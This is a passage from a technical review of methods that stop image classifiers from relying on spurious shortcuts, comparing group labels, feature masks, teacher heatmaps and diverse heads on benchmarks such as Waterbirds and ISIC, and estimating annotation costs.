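On ISIC, the evaluation groups combine the diagnosis with the presence of a patch, and group DRO was probably trained on these groups. Its accuracy on benign images with a patch was 63.2%, compared with 96.5% for ERM, which suggests that it relied less on the patches. A method that only balanced the two diagnoses would probably have kept using them, since they identify half the benign images perfectly. But the 63.2% figure varied by 14.8 points between runs, so it is weak evidence of which groups were used in training.

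Group DRO's score on Decoy-MNIST may be a copying error. Its average accuracy of 64.1%, its worst-group accuracy of 28.1% and both standard deviations are identical to those Heo and colleagues list elsewhere for a gradient penalty of strength 10. It would also be hard to explain why group DRO scored so far above ERM, which averaged only 15.1%, because the decoy reveals the digit in every training image and group DRO therefore has no group in which the decoy misleads. Of the three datasets, then, only ISIC is a usable test of group labels against masks.

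The comparisons between mask methods are more reliable. On Decoy-MNIST, PGD-Ex and the gradient penalty each reached about 50% accuracy in the worst group, while their combination reached 95.8%. Heo and colleagues report that their combined methods cut the error rate by 20% to 90% relative to the best earlier method. Worst-group error fell by 92% on Decoy-MNIST, 37% on the plants and 17% on ISIC, so the top of that range comes from the artificial task.

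The plant test suits mask methods because they train the network to ignore the pixels that the test replaces. Heo and colleagues call the improvement over ERM unsurprising for this reason. They also ran a harder test with random noise in the background. With the strongest noise, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% for ERM, 34.8% for the gradient penalty and 50.8% for PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty. The task has two classes, so even the best result was no better than guessing on the worse class.

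A fourth experiment used a pretrained ResNet-18 and about 600 images from six classes of Salient-Imagenet, a version of ImageNet with masks of relevant and irrelevant regions. It did not include group DRO, but it shows how much using masks reduces ordinary accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with noise in the irrelevant region |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 88.3% | 82.2% |
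| PGD-Ex | 93.8% | 90.2% |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 94.6% | 93.8% |

Noise lowered ERM's accuracy by 8.9 points but the combination's by only 0.8. On this dataset, the gradient penalty alone was less accurate than ERM even with the noise.

### More missed cancers on ISIC

Higher worst-group accuracy on ISIC came with lower accuracy on the malignant images. The table gives the accuracy on each group. The last column is the average of the two groups without patches, calculated from the published figures.

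| Method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | 72.4 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 68.3 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 67.2 |
| Avg-Ex | 62.3 | 97.8 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| PGD-Ex | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| IBP-Ex | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
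| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 66.6 | 99.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 |

(The worst-group scores in the earlier table are sometimes lower than the lowest group average here, because the worst group could differ from run to run.)

Compared with ERM, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign images without a patch by 11.2 points but lowered it on malignant images by 16.4 points, so the network would miss 164 more of every 1,000 cancers. Even the best combination would miss 92 more than ERM. Worst-group accuracy still improves because it measures only the group with the lowest accuracy, but a clinic would probably not accept this trade-off.

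The last column suggests that most of the gain in worst-group accuracy came from shifting errors between groups. On images without patches, all nine methods average between 65% and 70%, and the best is 2.2 points above ERM, which is less than the variation between runs in either group.

Such a shift could occur even if the network still used the patches. A network that relies on them treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer, which adds roughly the same amount to the malignancy score of every lesion without one. Raising the threshold for calling a lesion malignant would offset that increase. It would also make the network more likely to classify patched images as benign, and every mask method was indeed more accurate than ERM on those images.

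Heo and colleagues offer another explanation for the high accuracy on patched images. These photographs tend to show the lesion at a smaller scale, which may make them easier to classify even without the patch. Their test with painted-over patches supports this for the network trained with IBP-Ex and the gradient penalty together, whose accuracy on these images fell from 99.6% to 82.5% but stayed well above its 66.6% on benign images that never had a patch. The test doesn't support it for the network trained with PGD-Ex alone. That network's accuracy with the patches painted over was 62.2%, slightly below its 65.4% on images without a patch, so its success on patched images seems to come mostly from the patches.

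### Correcting a network with eight minority images

Delzer and Bender worked with much less data. For each dataset, they trained one ResNet-18 by ERM from random initial weights, then tried to correct that network with five methods. Every dataset except the follicles had 800 training images and 200 validation images, in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class had that class's usual shortcut value, so there were two minority groups of eight training images each. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two shortcut values and only the other was imbalanced, which left one minority group of eight training images.

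The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images. The follicle data kept their natural proportions, and their smallest group has 93.

The datasets cover simple and complex shortcuts. In Squares, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In the other datasets, the shortcut is the opacity of a watermark for smiling, gender for blond hair, the hospital's colour cast for the Camelyon17 tissue slides, and follicle size for the follicles.

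Last-layer retraining, group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC all received the same true group labels. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from a hidden layer, and RR-ClArC penalises the network's response to it. CFKD adds altered images that a teacher has checked, and it received the teacher's verdicts instead of group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and its last row is the unweighted average of the nine results.

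| Dataset | Uncorrected | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 50.3 | 4.8 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 4.8 | 34.1 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 42.7 | 1.5 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 39.4 | 35.8 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 52.1 |
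| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 43.0 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 53.9 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 75.6 | 60.5 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Average | 22.3 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 63.4 |

CFKD did best on four datasets and RR-ClArC on three. Group DRO did best on asymmetric Camelyon17, by more than ten points, and last-layer retraining did best on the follicle dataset. The follicle result may be due to a single photograph, since 70.8% and 66.7% are 17 and 16 correct answers out of 24.

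CFKD reduced performance on the worst group in asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The altered slides looked plausible to them, but judging whether a change turns healthy tissue into tumour takes a pathologist's training.

Individual figures in this table are unreliable because each comes from a single starting network, with settings chosen using two validation images per minority group. Delzer and Bender's second set of runs, which used group labels from clustered heatmaps, suggests how much the figures can vary. On symmetric Squares, these labels differed from the true ones for only about three of 1,000 images, yet RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy rose from 53.6% to 75.2%. On asymmetric Squares, about seven labels differed, and P-ClArC's worst-group accuracy fell from 63.0% to 32.2%.

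The oddest result is group DRO's on symmetric Smiling, which rose from 4.8% with the true labels to 40.8% with the clustered ones, although only 20% of the images that the clustering assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. Worse labels are unlikely to have caused a real improvement of that size. It is safer to assume that any single result could have been 20 or 30 points higher or lower.

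### The same labels used in different ways

The four methods with identical group labels show how much results depend on the way the labels are used. RR-ClArC beat group DRO on seven of the nine datasets, tied on one and lost on one, with an average lead of 12 points. This lead can't be due to better annotation, since both methods had the same labels. Because the results are noisy, the overall pattern is more convincing than any single row.

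Plots of the Squares networks suggest a reason. Images in that dataset differ mainly in the brightness of the square and of the background, so Delzer and Bender could draw the decision boundary in a plane. The ideal boundary is a vertical line, because only the square's brightness should matter. The uncorrected network's boundary was nearly horizontal. Group DRO produced an irregular boundary that covered about half of the minority region and lowered the network's confidence on the majority. RR-ClArC's boundary was smoother and closer to vertical.

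This fits how the two methods work. Group DRO gives the eight minority images more weight, so the network can meet the training objective by fitting those eight. RR-ClArC uses the images to estimate a single direction, then penalises the response to that direction on all the training images.

RR-ClArC should therefore gain more on the asymmetric versions, where one class has about 200 training images with each shortcut value and the direction is easier to estimate. Its improvement over the uncorrected network was larger on these versions for Squares, smiling and blond hair, but much smaller for Camelyon17. Delzer and Bender found no consistent difference between the two versions across all methods.

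The comparison is not entirely fair to group DRO. Developers normally use it to train a network from the start, but Delzer and Bender applied it to a network that had already learned the shortcut. On most of the datasets, that network also classified every training image correctly, so the group losses started close to zero. Group DRO therefore had little loss to reduce, and it often needed several hundred passes through the data. The table shows how well group DRO repairs a biased network, but the method may be better at preventing the bias than at removing it.

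Delzer and Bender also searched much more widely over settings for RR-ClArC than for group DRO. For RR-ClArC they tuned the layer, the way of computing the direction, the form of the loss and a penalty strength between 0.1 and 10 million, while for group DRO they tuned only the weight penalty. It is unclear which method this favoured, because a wide search can pick a bad model by luck when there are so few validation images.

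### New minority images for the same last layer

Last-layer retraining scored low because on most datasets it hardly changed the last layer. The original method uses held-out images, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare, so they used a balanced subset of the training images. The smallest group had eight images, which limited the subset to 32. On most datasets the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was almost zero.

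The follicles were an exception. The balanced subset contained 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and last-layer retraining did well.

Delzer and Bender also left out the original procedure's penalty on the weights and its averaging over several balanced draws. How they balanced the groups may also have mattered. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that the method's success with Swin-Tiny, an image transformer, depended on whether the groups were balanced by discarding, repeating or reweighting images. Discarding wastes the most data when one group has only eight images.

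Delzer and Bender also suggest that the results on Squares were poor because the last layer may be the wrong place to correct such simple features. Their own results with CFKD are evidence against this. In this study, CFKD also changed only the last layer and started from the same network, but it reached 88.3% on symmetric Squares, compared with 4.8% for last-layer retraining. On asymmetric Smiling, CFKD reached 84.4% and last-layer retraining reached 1.5%. The network must therefore already have had the features for a good classifier, and last-layer retraining instead lacked minority images that the network had not already memorised.

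This is the clearest case in either study of a difference caused by the amount of minority data. It agrees with the follicle result, where last-layer retraining had 93 real images from each group and CFKD gained no advantage from its extra images. A developer who can collect a few dozen more minority examples may not need a more complex method.

### The teacher as a source of information

CFKD requires a judgement on whether each extra image still belongs to its original class. Delzer and Bender used an oracle for this, a network trained on a version of the data with groups of equal size. They generated four altered images for every training and validation image, or about 4,000 for most datasets, and the oracle judged them all. A human expert would have had to make 4,000 judgements in its place, whereas labelling the same dataset by group takes 1,000.

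The oracle was trained on the task with balanced data, so CFKD's lead over the other methods comes partly from its indirect access to better data.

Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, use a teacher more directly. They assume that an unbiased network for the task already exists, such as a large vision-language model trained on very diverse data. For each image they compute a heatmap of what influenced the teacher's output, and train a smaller student until its own heatmap matches. With *g*ᵀ for the teacher's heatmap and *g*ˢ for the student's, the loss for one image is:

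$$d(g^{T},g^{S})=\frac{\lVert g^{T}-g^{S}\rVert_1}{\sqrt{\lVert g^{T}\rVert_1\,\lVert g^{S}\rVert_1}}$$

The denominator makes the loss independent of the overall scale of the heatmaps. Bassi and colleagues average the loss over several resolutions, because coarse heatmaps are less noisy and easier to match. Half the time, the heatmaps explain the class that the teacher scores highest. Otherwise, they explain another class chosen at random, so that the student also learns why the teacher gives other classes lower scores. If the background did not influence the teacher, it should not influence a student with the same heatmaps either.

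The student in effect receives a soft feature mask for every image without anyone drawing one. Unlike a drawn outline, this mask can separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as a digit's shape and colour, if the teacher separates them.

The table compares this method with copying the teacher's hidden features and with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which needs training data divided into environments. The gap is accuracy on data like the training set minus accuracy on data without the usual correlation. COCO-on-Places consists of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, much like Waterbirds.

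| Method | Accuracy on shifted data, coloured digits | Accuracy gap, COCO-on-Places |
|---|---|---|
| Matching heatmaps | 98.2% | 4.4 points |
| Matching hidden features | 92.1% | 15.1 points |
| IRM | 60.2% | 52.1 points |

Bassi and colleagues also report better results than mask-based penalties. They point out that these penalties usually need unbiased data to set their strength, while their own method does not. This is true of training the student, but the teacher still had to be made robust in some way. The comparison between the first two rows is the fairest, since both students had a teacher. It suggests that heatmaps pass on less of the shortcut than hidden features do, while the gap to IRM reflects the value of an unbiased teacher more than the value of group labels.

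### Tables that combine results from different papers

Many papers include larger comparisons on Waterbirds and CelebA, but they often take some of their numbers from elsewhere. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) sorts its methods by how much group-label information they need, which should show how much the labels help. Group DRO and reweighting are listed near the top because both use group labels for training and tuning. On Waterbirds, the table lists 91.4% for group DRO and 87.6% for reweighting.

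Group DRO's apparent lead of almost four points over reweighting on Waterbirds seems to come from the tuning rather than from better use of the same labels. The reweighting score is the one that Idrissi and colleagues had published, and in their own search, which treated both methods alike, group DRO reached 87.1%.

Differences between networks can have an even larger effect. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) presents a method that corrects a trained network without group labels or retraining. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.9% to 63.8%, which the paper compares with 91.4% for group DRO. But the new method ran on a ResNet-18, while the group DRO score comes from a ResNet-50. Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9% from a ResNet-50 with ERM alone, 29 points more than the uncorrected ResNet-18. That difference is about as large as the 27.6 points between the two methods.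 The paper acknowledges the mismatch and describes its method as a complement to retraining.

The comparison on CelebA is fairer because both sides used a ResNet-50. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%, far below the 81.1% the paper lists for Just Train Twice, which needs group labels only for tuning.

ISIC has the same problem. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* tuned Just Train Twice on ISIC by validation worst-group accuracy, which led to a first training run of a single pass and an upweighting factor of 50. But the paper did not retrain group DRO on any dataset, and it copied the scores for GEORGE, which clusters hidden features into groups, from GEORGE's original paper. None of these three papers' tables includes a method that trains on feature masks.

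### Whether the location of the shortcut adds anything

None of the comparisons above uses the same network, tuning effort and annotation budget for both masks and group labels. Heo and colleagues used the same network for both on ISIC but apparently tuned the two methods differently. Delzer and Bender did not test any penalty on masked pixels.

The ISIC experiment by Rieger and colleagues is still the most direct evidence on what a mask adds to a group label. CDEP improved the AUC by only 0.01 over leaving out the patched images. But the test set contained no malignant lesions with a patch, the case in which ignoring the patch matters most.

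The existing ISIC masks would allow a better test, because a developer could derive group labels from them and train group DRO on those labels. Both methods would then use information about which images have a patch, but only the mask method would also use the patch's location. If both were tuned equally thoroughly, any remaining difference would come from the location information or from how each method uses its annotations.

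Worst-group accuracy would not be enough to judge the result, because moving the decision threshold can raise it. The developer would also need to compare how well each network separates benign from malignant lesions in images without patches, and how much its scores change when someone pastes a patch next to a cancer.

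## Data in which the shortcut always agrees with the label

If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, the correlation is complete and both minority groups are empty. A classifier that uses only the background makes no mistakes in training, so no training example shows that it has learned the wrong feature.

### Four rules that fit the same data

Suppose a core feature x₁ and a shortcut x₂ are each +1 or −1, and both equal the label in every training example. The training set then contains only (+1, +1), a waterbird on water, and (−1, −1), a landbird on land. A rule that fits it perfectly can give either label to each of the other two combinations, so there are four such rules.

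| Rule | Answer for a waterbird on land (+1, −1) | Answer for a landbird on water (−1, +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the core feature | Waterbird | Landbird |
| Follow the shortcut | Landbird | Waterbird |
| "Waterbird" only if both inputs are +1 | Landbird | Landbird |
| "Waterbird" if either input is +1 | Waterbird | Waterbird |

All four rules classify every training example correctly, so reweighting the examples cannot favor one rule over another. A mask on x₂ singles out the first rule, because it is the only one whose output does not depend on x₂.

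In this case, the two inputs to the logistic classifier from the earlier sections, with score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, are equal in every example, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step. The difference w₁ − w₂, which is the score of a waterbird on land, therefore keeps its starting value. For example, if the weights start at 0 and 2 and end at 1 and 3, the score stays at −2. Reweighting the examples only changes how fast the weights grow. A penalty on large weights shrinks the difference towards zero, which moves the predicted probability for a waterbird on land towards one half. A gradient penalty on the masked input pushes w₂ towards zero, so the classifier has to predict the label from x₁ alone.

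Real networks tend to rely on the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network trained on data where the core feature is whether two inputs differ and the shortcut is a simpler, linear feature. It proves that the shortcut inevitably dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible. *Attention IoU* (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on Waterbirds fell from 81% to 21% as the share of images whose background matched the bird rose from 50% to 100%.

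### Reweighting and refitting with empty groups

Without minority examples, the only groups left for group DRO are the two classes. It can balance waterbirds against landbirds, but the group labels add no information to the class labels.

JTT still finds misclassified images, but they are all majority images. Some may show a lake that looks like a forest. Giving the misclassified images more weight doesn't give the second network any images of birds on the wrong background.

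Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested these methods in *Diversify and Disambiguate* after removing the minority groups from several training sets. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The face task is to recognise a slightly open mouth, and the shortcut is lipstick. The text task, MultiNLI, has three classes.

| Method | Waterbirds | Open mouth, lipstick | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
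| ERM | 7.0% | 57.0% | 22.8% |
| JTT | 26.5% | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 39.8% |

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 47.1% on Waterbirds was much higher than ERM's, but slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its average accuracy was only 55.6%. The gains on MultiNLI are more substantial. The training data contained no minority examples to upweight, so these gains probably come from regularisation, class balancing or tuning.

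Last-layer retraining needs a balanced set. None can be drawn from this training data, but a small one collected elsewhere is enough. In the example with two inputs, labelled examples of the two missing combinations eliminate every rule except the first. In a real network, the earlier layers must also represent the bird, and pretraining often ensures that they do.

Lee and colleagues retrained the last layer on 4 to 128 balanced images, and compared this with ERM on a training set to which they had added the same number of minority images. The labels helped last-layer retraining much more. This makes sense because 128 images barely affect the average loss on a training set of more than 4,500, while last-layer retraining uses only the balanced images.

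### Masks made from a phrase

Masks don't depend on minority examples, and software can sometimes draw them. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. Their method, GALS, works as follows:

1. Give CLIP the phrases "a photo of a bird" and "an image of a bird".
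2. For each training image, compute a heatmap of the regions that make the image match each phrase, and average the two.
3. Scale the heatmap to values between 0 and 1, and use it as a soft mask A of the relevant region.
4. Train a ResNet-50 with a penalty on input gradients outside that region.

The loss over m images adds this penalty to the usual cross-entropy:

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\log\hat y_i+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\frac{dy}{dx_i}\,(1-A_i)\right|$$

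The user writes one description of the task and marks no images. CLIP only has to find the bird, which is easier for it than telling waterbirds from landbirds. When Petryk and colleagues used CLIP to classify the birds directly, its worst-group accuracy was 43.5%.

The GALS paper tests the method at complete correlation on Waterbirds-100, whose training set has 3,694 landbirds on land, 1,101 waterbirds on water and no others. It compares this with the standard dataset, where the correlation is 95%. One baseline gives more weight to the rarer class, and another, the Attention Branch Network, learns on its own which regions to emphasise. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over ten runs where the paper reports it.

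| Method | 95% correlation | 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no training on birds | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP's features | 56.9 | 32.2 |
| Ordinary training | 73.1 ± 2.2 | 34.3 ± 7.3 |
| Class weighting | 73.7 ± 2.0 | 34.8 ± 6.7 |
| Attention Branch Network | 65.0 ± 2.8 | 41.6 ± 6.8 |
| GALS | 76.5 ± 2.4 | 56.7 ± 3.9 |

The masks added 3.5 points to ordinary training at 95% correlation and 22.4 points at 100%, where group labels help least. At 95% correlation, GALS still scored far below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with group DRO.

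In the table, ordinary training with 240 minority images reached 73.1%, while GALS without any reached 56.7%. A developer who can photograph a few hundred birds in unusual places may therefore gain more from those photographs than from automatic masks.

GALS also benefited somewhat from the balanced Waterbirds validation set. Petryk and colleagues tuned its settings on the 95% version and kept them for Waterbirds-100. They did not use group labels for tuning, but ordinary accuracy on a balanced set still penalises a model for relying on the background. A developer with those validation images could also use them to refit the last layer.

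The masks were coarse because CLIP's heatmaps had only 7 × 7 cells. For the network trained with these masks, the most influential point lay on the bird in 59.3% of test images, compared with 46.5% for ordinary training. The network did worse where CLIP had failed to find the bird.

*PARIC* (2025), a follow-up to GALS, reports much higher scores on Waterbirds-100, including 95.7% for GALS across all waterbirds. If half of those waterbirds were on land, GALS must have classified at least 91% of the ones on land correctly, compared with 56.7% in the original study. The test images or the evaluation probably differed, and without accuracies for each group, the new scores are weak evidence about robustness.

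### Boxes on one image in a hundred

Rao and colleagues tested whether annotating a few images is enough. They used bounding boxes for a random 1% of the Waterbirds-100 training images, about 48 images, and trained the network to keep its attributions inside the boxes. They also removed the minority groups from the validation set, because tuning on a balanced set reveals information about the test data. This makes their test stricter than the one in GALS.

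They also reversed the task. With complete correlation, the same training labels can mean "waterbird or landbird" or "water or land", and the network can learn which is intended only from the mask. For the background task, they marked the region outside the box as relevant and scored the test images by background.

The table gives accuracy on the two groups missing from training and on all test images. B-cos networks are built so that their attributions describe their computation exactly. The results for the standard ResNet-50 are for guidance at the last convolutional layer.

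| Network and training | Bird task: landbird on water | Bird task: waterbird on land | Bird task: all | Background task: landbird on water | Background task: waterbird on land | Background task: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, no boxes | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 | 62.8 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| B-cos, Energy loss | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |
| B-cos, L₁ loss | 37.0 | 51.1 | 69.5 | 67.7 | 58.8 | 82.2 |
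| ResNet-50, no boxes | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 | 60.4 | 46.3 | 78.1 |
| ResNet-50, Energy loss | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 | 59.4 | 56.5 | 78.9 |

Without boxes, training on either task produces the same network. On a bird whose background doesn't match, an answer that is right for one task is wrong for the other, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. The Energy loss improved B-cos networks on both tasks, so the boxes moved them towards whichever feature the developer wanted.

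With the B-cos model on birds, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 56.1% for waterbirds on land, but only from 37.2% to 40.4% for landbirds on water. Rao and colleagues report the first result as worst-group accuracy because they always count waterbirds on land as the worst group, even though landbirds on water did worse. With the L₁ loss, accuracy for landbirds on water did not rise.

The standard ResNet-50 benefited more on the bird task. Its lower group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 56.1%, about the same as that of GALS, which had a mask for every image. But guiding the same network at its input layer gave only 42.4% accuracy on landbirds on water and lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 47.9%.

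In the example with two inputs, a mask leaves only one rule, but on real photographs these networks still misclassified over 40% of the birds in their worst group. Poor features are probably not the cause, since Izmailov and colleagues did well on the standard benchmark by refitting only the last layer of a pretrained network. More likely, the penalties were too weak to stop the network from using the background, some of which lies inside the boxes. Masks worked much better on Decoy-MNIST, where the shortcut also always agrees with the label, but the decoy there does not overlap the digit.

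### Swapped backgrounds and missing patches

Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025) achieved the highest recent score on Waterbirds-100 in *Invariance Pair Guidance* by showing the network the missing combinations of bird and background. They made pairs of images with the same bird, once on water and once on land. At each training step, their method first changes the network so that its internal evidence for each class is similar for both images in a pair. It then takes an ordinary training step, but limits that step if the network still predicts different classes for the two images in too many pairs.

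With 124 pairs, worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 37.9% for ERM. Just 40 pairs provided most of the benefit, reaching 83.9%, while 1,208 pairs reached 87.0%. Making each pair requires an outline of the bird and a new background, which is more work than drawing a box but feasible for a hundred images.

Surner and colleagues compare this with 56.7% for GALS and 56.1% for the best box-guided network. However, each pair contains a bird on the wrong background, so the method trained on images from groups that were absent from the other two methods' training data. The comparison also lacks a network simply trained on the swapped images as extra labelled examples, or one with its last layer refitted on them, so it is unclear how much the special training step adds.

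On the reversed task, they list GALS at 72.9% and their own method at 86.7%, a lead of 13.8 points. But 72.9% is the figure Petryk and colleagues give for ordinary training. GALS scored 7.3 points higher, at about 80.2%, so the lead is about 6.5 points.

Masks can also miss part of a shortcut. *What is Missing?* (2026) added artificial patches to all the benign training images in ISIC and to none of the malignant ones. A mask can mark the patch on a benign image, but it can't mark the absence of a patch on a malignant image, which the network can still treat as evidence of cancer. The paper penalised the network's response to both the patch and its absence. The combined penalty gave the highest average accuracy on images without patches and on images with the patches moved to the malignant lesions. On average it did about as well as a network trained on unbiased data.

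### Classifiers that disagree

Another approach is to keep several of the rules that fit the training data and choose between them later. Lee and colleagues do this in DivDis, which trains one network with two or more final layers, called heads. Every head learns the training labels, but the heads also have to give different answers on a set of unlabelled images from the setting where the model will be used. The loss is:

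$$\sum_i L_{\mathrm{class}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term is the classification loss of each head fᵢ. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which is zero when the predictions are independent. The last term keeps each head from predicting the same class for every unlabelled image.

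The four rules from the start of this section show why this can work. Suppose all four combinations of bird and background are equally common in the unlabelled images. Of the six possible pairs of rules, only the core rule and the shortcut rule have zero mutual information. Two heads that minimise the loss will therefore become a bird classifier and a background classifier. One labelled image of a waterbird on land is then enough to tell which head to keep.

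DivDis chooses between its heads using labels on the examples where they differ most. With 16 labels, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on Waterbirds, 85.6% on the open-mouth task and 71.5% on MultiNLI, all with complete correlation between the shortcut and the label. Training two separate networks and choosing the better one in the same way gave only 36.0% on Waterbirds, so the disagreement term is needed. DivDis with 4 labels also did better than last-layer retraining with 128.

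These label counts leave out the unlabelled images that DivDis uses. For Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues used the balanced validation set for these images, which last-layer retraining didn't have access to. DivDis doesn't require anyone to locate or name the shortcut, but unlike training with masks, it does need images in which the shortcut and the core feature disagree.

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues varied the unlabelled images to see how much this matters. Each image combined a handwritten digit, which was the shortcut, with a photograph of a car or truck. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that trains models one after another and rewards each new model for disagreeing with the earlier ones on unlabelled images.

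DivDis did best when half the unlabelled images contradicted the correlation, and D-BAT when all of them did. With other mixtures, a method could lose up to 30 points of accuracy. The example with two inputs shows why the best mixtures differ. If every unlabelled image contradicts the correlation, the core rule and the shortcut rule always give opposite answers. D-BAT rewards this disagreement, but DivDis minimises mutual information, which is highest here because each answer determines the other. If none of the images contradicts the correlation, all four rules give the same answers, and both methods fall to chance.

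Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best choice of network and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points on standard benchmarks, including Waterbirds. Training more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement.

Finding a suitable mixture of unlabelled data can require annotation. Lee and colleagues applied DivDis to chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, a thin tube used to treat it. They chose the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing whether each X-ray shows one. On patients without a drain, DivDis reached an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.717 for ERM, a much smaller gain than on the benchmarks.

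Masks can also replace the final labels. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing each head's heatmap with a box or outline of the object and keeping the head that relies on the right region. On their images of digits and vehicles, one training image was enough to see which head used the vehicle. This is a much less demanding use of a mask than a gradient penalty, since the mask is only used to choose the better of two finished classifiers. But making the heads differ still requires unlabelled images that break the correlation.

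## What each kind of label costs and how few are enough

Drawing a mask takes far longer than labelling a background as land or water. Researchers who build image datasets have timed both tasks, so a developer can estimate how many hours each method needs and how much of the labelling they can skip.

### Seconds per label

*What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) examines how little annotation a segmentation network needs. It estimates that a yes-or-no label for one class of object takes 1 second per image. Crowd workers in the study took 2.4 seconds to click on an object and 10.9 seconds to draw a squiggle on it. The paper cites 54 to 79 seconds for an accurate outline. The upper figure comes from the COCO dataset, where 1,000 outlines took 22 hours.

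More recent data support the figure for simple labels. In *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), 187 people rated damage to buildings in aerial images. The median time per building was between 1.3 and 2.0 seconds, depending on whether the image came from a drone, a crewed aircraft or a satellite. A group label needs a similarly quick judgement, so 1 to 2 seconds is a reasonable estimate.

The time needed to draw a bounding box depends on the method. Traditionally, annotators drag the corners of the box, which usually lie outside the object, and adjust them until the box is tight. In extreme clicking, they click on the object's highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) reports 7 seconds per box for extreme clicking and 34.5 seconds for the traditional method. This comparison favours extreme clicking a little too much, because the 34.5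 seconds seems to include 9 seconds for checking the box. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports 25.5 seconds for traditional drawing alone and 7.4 seconds for extreme clicking by trained Google annotators.

Some published times for boxes are much higher because they cover more work. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) gives 50.2 seconds per object on COCO, but 43.2 of those seconds are spent naming the categories in the image and finding each object. A Waterbirds image has one bird and already has a class label, so only the remaining 7 seconds apply.

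All these times are for things that anyone can recognise. Rao and colleagues warn that even boxes can be expensive when they require expert knowledge. A lay person can often provide group labels or masks of the shortcut even for medical images if a doctor has already supplied the class labels, because anyone can see a plaster beside a mole or a purple tint on a tissue slide. But marking the cell layers of a follicle takes a specialist.

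Fast labels also contain mistakes, which matter more in small groups. When an object was present, Bearman and colleagues' workers missed it only 1.0% of the time. If annotators got 1% of the Waterbirds backgrounds wrong, about 11 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water would be labelled as on land, alongside 55 waterbirds correctly labelled that way. One in six images in this group, the smallest, would then be mislabelled.

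### A budget for Waterbirds

The table applies these times to Waterbirds as if people had to annotate its outlines and backgrounds by hand, although the benchmark already includes both. The assumed times are 1 to 2 seconds for a group label, 7 seconds for a box and 54 to 79 seconds for a mask.

| Annotation | Labels | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mask on every training image | 4,795 | 72–105 hours |
| Box on every training image | 4,795 | 9 hours |
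| Group label on every training image | 4,795 | 1.3–2.7 hours |
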